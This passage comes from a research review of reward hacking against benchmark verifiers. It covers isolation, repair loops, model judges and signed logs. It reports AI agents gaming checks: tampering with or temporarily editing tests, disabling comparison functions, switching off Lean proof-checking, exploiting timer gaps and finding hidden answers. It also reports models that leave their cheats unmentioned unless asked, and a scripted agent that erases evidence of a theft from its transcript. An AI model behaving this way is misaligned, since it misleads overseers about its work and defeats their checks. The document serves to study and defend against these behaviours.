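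The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt, with three attempts at each task. An attack counts as a success only if it passes the verifier and GPT-5.6 Sol judges it to be a hack. A *verifier-aware* attacker has read the verifier's source code.

| Opus 5's instructions | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
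| Attack with the verifier's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Do the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

### Isolation, secrecy and the checks themselves

Separation prevents the agent from changing the tests or the tools that run them. The eight known exploits all depended on such changes, so their success rate fell from 95.4% to 18.3% before anyone repaired a check. After separation, Opus 5 did better without the hints than with them, probably because the hints described attacks that no longer worked.

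Isolation gave almost no protection against an attacker who could read the verifier. With grading separated, Opus 5 succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without the verifier's source code and 96.1% with it, against the same checks. Most of the separated verifiers' apparent strength therefore came from secrecy. Secrecy is useful, but a developer can lose it all at once, for instance when a model has seen the benchmark's code in training.

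The verifier-aware rate is the best measure of the checks' own quality, and repair lowered it to 63.1%. Opus 5 succeeded in at least one of three attacks on 71.6% of tasks, and about 88% of its attacks on those tasks succeeded. All three attacks failed on each of the other 29 tasks. The repairs therefore either stopped Opus 5 on a task, at least for three attempts, or barely hindered it.

Isolation and repair each achieved little alone. Against a verifier-aware Opus 5, separation without repair lowered the success rate by 3.2 percentage points, repair without separation by 6.5, and the two together by 36.2. An attacker needs only one open route. If tampering works with probability *a* and exploiting weak checks works independently with probability *b*, the chance that at least one works is

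$$1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, this is 99%. Blocking all tampering reduces it only to 90%, and halving *b* alone only to 94.5%, but doing both reduces it to 45%.

Luna's ability to read the verifier while looking for weaknesses also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues removed this access, the final verifiers let through 91.2% of Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks. A weak attacker with the source code finds faults that it would miss by guessing, but a stronger one might not need the source to find them.

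The contrast was sharper on KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing faster programs for graphics processors. After repair, none of Opus 5's attacks without hints succeeded on the 53 tasks tested, but 81.1% succeeded when it had the source code. Testing only the attacks without hints would have made these verifiers look sound. Isolation is also harder here, because the verifier has to run the submitted program to time it.

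*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about isolation by analysing what six standard isolation methods would have prevented in a collection of human-labelled agent runs. A separate grading environment would have removed most of the ways to reach the tests, answers or score. None of the six methods would have helped when the checks were too weak or when a grading error led to a pass.

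In two of the examples, an agent got past a separate grader. One agent submitted a Lean project with a setting that turned off part of Lean's proof checking, and the grader rebuilt the project with that setting. The checker's configuration should be part of the trusted base, but the grader took it from the submission. In the other example, the agent found the hidden answers on the public internet and submitted them in the correct format.

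### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues compared their loop with a single repair. For the single repair, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and gave them to the repairing model all at once. The table gives Opus 5's results per attempt.

| Method | Verifier-aware attacks that succeeded | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
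| One repair, honest work protected | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, no protection | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Up to 15 rounds, honest work protected | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Up to 15 rounds, no protection | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The protected loop stopped more attacks than either single repair, but honest passes fell by about three points. Without the protection, the loop would have stopped slightly more attacks but rejected a great deal of honest work. Each full run cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, roughly six times as much as the single repair, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computation.

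Repetition also helps in its own right, because a repair adds code that can have new faults, and attacks collected before the repair can't expose them. In a task to fix a bug in Astropy, the first repair stopped submitted tests from replacing the real ones. The next attacks disabled the function that the verifier used to compare answers, and then the function that replaced it. Later attacks made up answers or skipped tests. The single repair left the comparison function open to interference, and Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts but never beat the version from the loop.

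Repairing a verifier can make it reject honest solutions if the repairs are checked against too few of them, as earlier experiments by Zhong and colleagues show. On KernelBench, they tested each repair against only one reference solution. The final verifier stopped every attack in their evaluation but also rejected every honest solution, because the repairs had blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the reference solution didn't use. Relaxing two of the defences brought the honest pass rate back above 90% without letting the attacks through. On Terminal Bench, where a fresh agent tested each repair, the honest pass rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

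Stored solutions and fresh agents catch different mistakes. In the later study, one repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected the fresh agent's program, which used a file that the repair had removed from the list. The repairing model put the file back on the list and kept its new checks. Neither test covers every honest solution, and a repair can also make a task harder without making it impossible.

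Changing the verifier can't fix every weakness. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test container, this leaves the same visible result as only deleting the file, so a verifier that inspects the result can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### Relying on a model judge

All these attack rates depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts. If Sol missed one hack in ten, the true verifier-aware rate after repair would be about 70% instead of 63.1%. Missing the same share at every stage would barely affect the comparison between stages. But hacks need more convincing output to pass repaired verifiers, so those that still pass may look more like honest work. If Sol misses more of those, the true decline is smaller than the measured one. The honest pass rates, by contrast, may be too high, because no judge checked whether those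 passes were honest.

Evidence from other studies on model judges is mixed. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched human verdicts on only 19 of 25 cases. The human check deliberately concentrated on difficult cases, so this is not a typical error rate. Even so, people disagreed with both judges on five of the 23 checked cases where the judges agreed, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

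A judge's accuracy also depends on what evidence it can read. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a detector that saw only the agent's transcript was correct 36% of the time, while their own system, which also used evidence from the machines that ran the task, was correct 96%. Transcripts often omit facts such as which files the grader received.

Judges become less reliable when models train against them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared hacks from models trained with and without a judge. The share of hacks followed by a block of explanation was 5% without the judge and 29% with it, and such explanations made the judge more likely to accept a hack. Nobody trained Opus 5 against Sol's verdicts, so this is less of a concern for the Terminal Bench figures than for a training run that uses a similar judge.

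*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by adding known shortcuts to each task and automatically recording when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but can't detect any others.

### Would more rounds close the gap?

Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. It was still falling at the end, but the last five rounds lowered it by only about two-thirds as much as the five before. If the drops kept shrinking in that proportion, the rate would level off at about 55%. This is a rough guess, because each figure comes from about 306 attempts and a change of four points could easily be chance.

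The loop's stopping rule gives another reason to expect a limit. If Luna had a one-in-five chance of finding a remaining weakness on each attempt, it would miss it three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the loop could then stop. On one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after three failed attacks by GPT-5.6 Terra, which replaced Luna as the attacker on that collection. Opus 5 then found a way to do the work on a part of the machine that the timer didn't measure. More attempts per round or a stronger attacker would probably help more than a higher limit on rounds, which can't help a task whose loop has already stopped.

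*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports much better results from a similar loop. Its tool, BenchJack, achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a task. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated attacks and repairs cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had none left within three rounds. However, a task counts as hackable here only if the attacking tool can find a way to hack it. The KernelBench results are a reason for caution, because they show that a verifier can withstand every attack of one kind and still fail against most attacks of another.

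### Treating the submission as hostile

The Terminal Bench experiment mostly repaired existing verifiers. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built the verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* on the assumption that the submitted code might attack them. The benchmark has 69 long programming projects, each divided into 5 to 15 steps, and the agent builds each step on its own earlier code.

Each step has a verifier in a separate container. The verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a restricted account that can't write the score or read the expected outputs. If the build fails or some of the tests don't run, the step gets zero, so an agent gains nothing by breaking the grading.

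Many of the projects follow public standards whose official tests a model may have seen in training. For projects that move to a newer version of a standard, the verifiers therefore also use altered tests. In the Ethereum project, for example, the altered tests use different account balances and computation limits, so the correct outputs differ. For tasks that reward speed, the verifiers generate new inputs when grading starts and measure correctness and speed on separate inputs. These precautions stop a program from passing with memorized answers, but they don't stop it from exploiting a missing requirement.

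Zeng, Liu and Lin also attacked their own verifiers during development. One early version accepted 62 of 133 cases from a program that read the expected outputs. Another measured a 194-fold speedup for a program that stored its earlier answers, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. They blocked each successful attack and tested the new check against both the attack and the reference solution.

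They don't report how often a fresh, verifier-aware attacker beats the finished verifiers, so the benchmark can't be compared directly with the repaired Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed every step of a project in 18.5% of its attempts, so the verifiers wrongly accepted a whole project in at most that share of them. Nobody had asked the model to attack the verifiers, though, so an attacker might exceed that limit.

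### A record that the agent can't edit

Isolation protects the score, but a judge also needs trustworthy evidence of how the agent reached it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, recorded every command and file operation in a signed log stored on a machine outside the agent's sandbox. Changing an entry later makes the signature check fail. The agents worked on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, where passing an altered task means the agent cheated.

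Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, always with a special case in its code. Across three Claude models, a judge caught all 55 cheats. Fixed rules applied to the signed log and other records caught only 27, because they checked for signs such as copied test values and missed special cases written in other ways. The judge did equally well when it saw only the agent's final report, because every agent that cheated admitted it when asked for a report. When not asked for one, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

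The log was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet edited a failing test to make it pass, ran it, then restored the original. Ghosh also wrote scripted agents to test what happens when agents can edit the transcript that a judge reads. One sent out a secret password, then deleted the evidence from the transcript. This fooled a simple stand-in for a judge, but the signed log still showed the theft. In 40 runs where Sonnet had the same opportunity, it never touched the transcript, so the protection is mainly against behaviour these models haven't yet shown.

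A signed log accurately records that an agent wrote a certain line of code, but someone still has to decide whether that line is a fake, so the log doesn't make the verifier more accurate. Simple changes to the prompt had a larger effect on how often Sonnet cheated. On 60 impossible tasks, it cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when the prompt added that the session was recorded, and once when the prompt said not to write special cases for the tests.

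### Institutions instead of patches

If the Qwen team is right that models eventually outgrow any fixed reward, repairing verifiers one by one may not work in the long run. One proposal is to treat verification as a problem of institutional design, like the design of courts, where any participant may be wrong or dishonest.

An agent could appeal if it thought a task was impossible or a test was wrong, but it would have to supply evidence that others could check. After finishing, it would report any shortcuts it had taken and earn a separate reward if the report was accurate. A verifier would keep a record of past hacks and write new tests aimed at them. Disagreements would go to judges with more time and information, and finally to people. Random audits would cover cases where everyone agreed, in case the agent had fooled them all.

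To discourage false appeals, the agent would state the probability *p* that its appeal will succeed and pay a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it does and *p*² if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An agent with a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 if it says so and 0.8 if it claims to be certain. The rule makes honesty about the chance of success the best policy, but success means convincing the judge, who may be wrong.

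Some evidence supports parts of this design. GPT-5 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when it could stop and call for a person, and the agents in *Truthgate* confessed when asked. But neither study trained a model under these incentives, and a model that gains from hiding its shortcuts may learn to report them less candidly.

The best reply starts from Zhong and colleagues' distinction between developers and agents. A developer who wants a high score can bypass any defence in the code by giving the agent the answers, so preventing that requires rules and incentives. An agent has only the access the test gives it, and engineers can restrict that access and strengthen the checks. On Terminal Bench, separation alone stopped most known attacks, without appeals or confessions. A system of judges also gives a trained model more parties to persuade, and the study of judges in training found that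 models learn to write hacks that look more innocent. Where an exact check exists, as for matrix multiplication, the extra judges add nothing.

The reply is convincing about what to do first, since many tasks still have faults that cost a few dollars to fix. It is less convincing as a complete answer, because 63.1% of verifier-aware attacks still succeeded after 15 rounds of engineering. The two approaches are also more similar than they sound, because the repair loop already has an attacker, a reviewer and a judge, and its fresh solver works somewhat like an appeal on behalf of honest authors. But the loop lacks a person to decide whether a solution is acceptable when the task description doesn't say, and more computing can't replace that decision.
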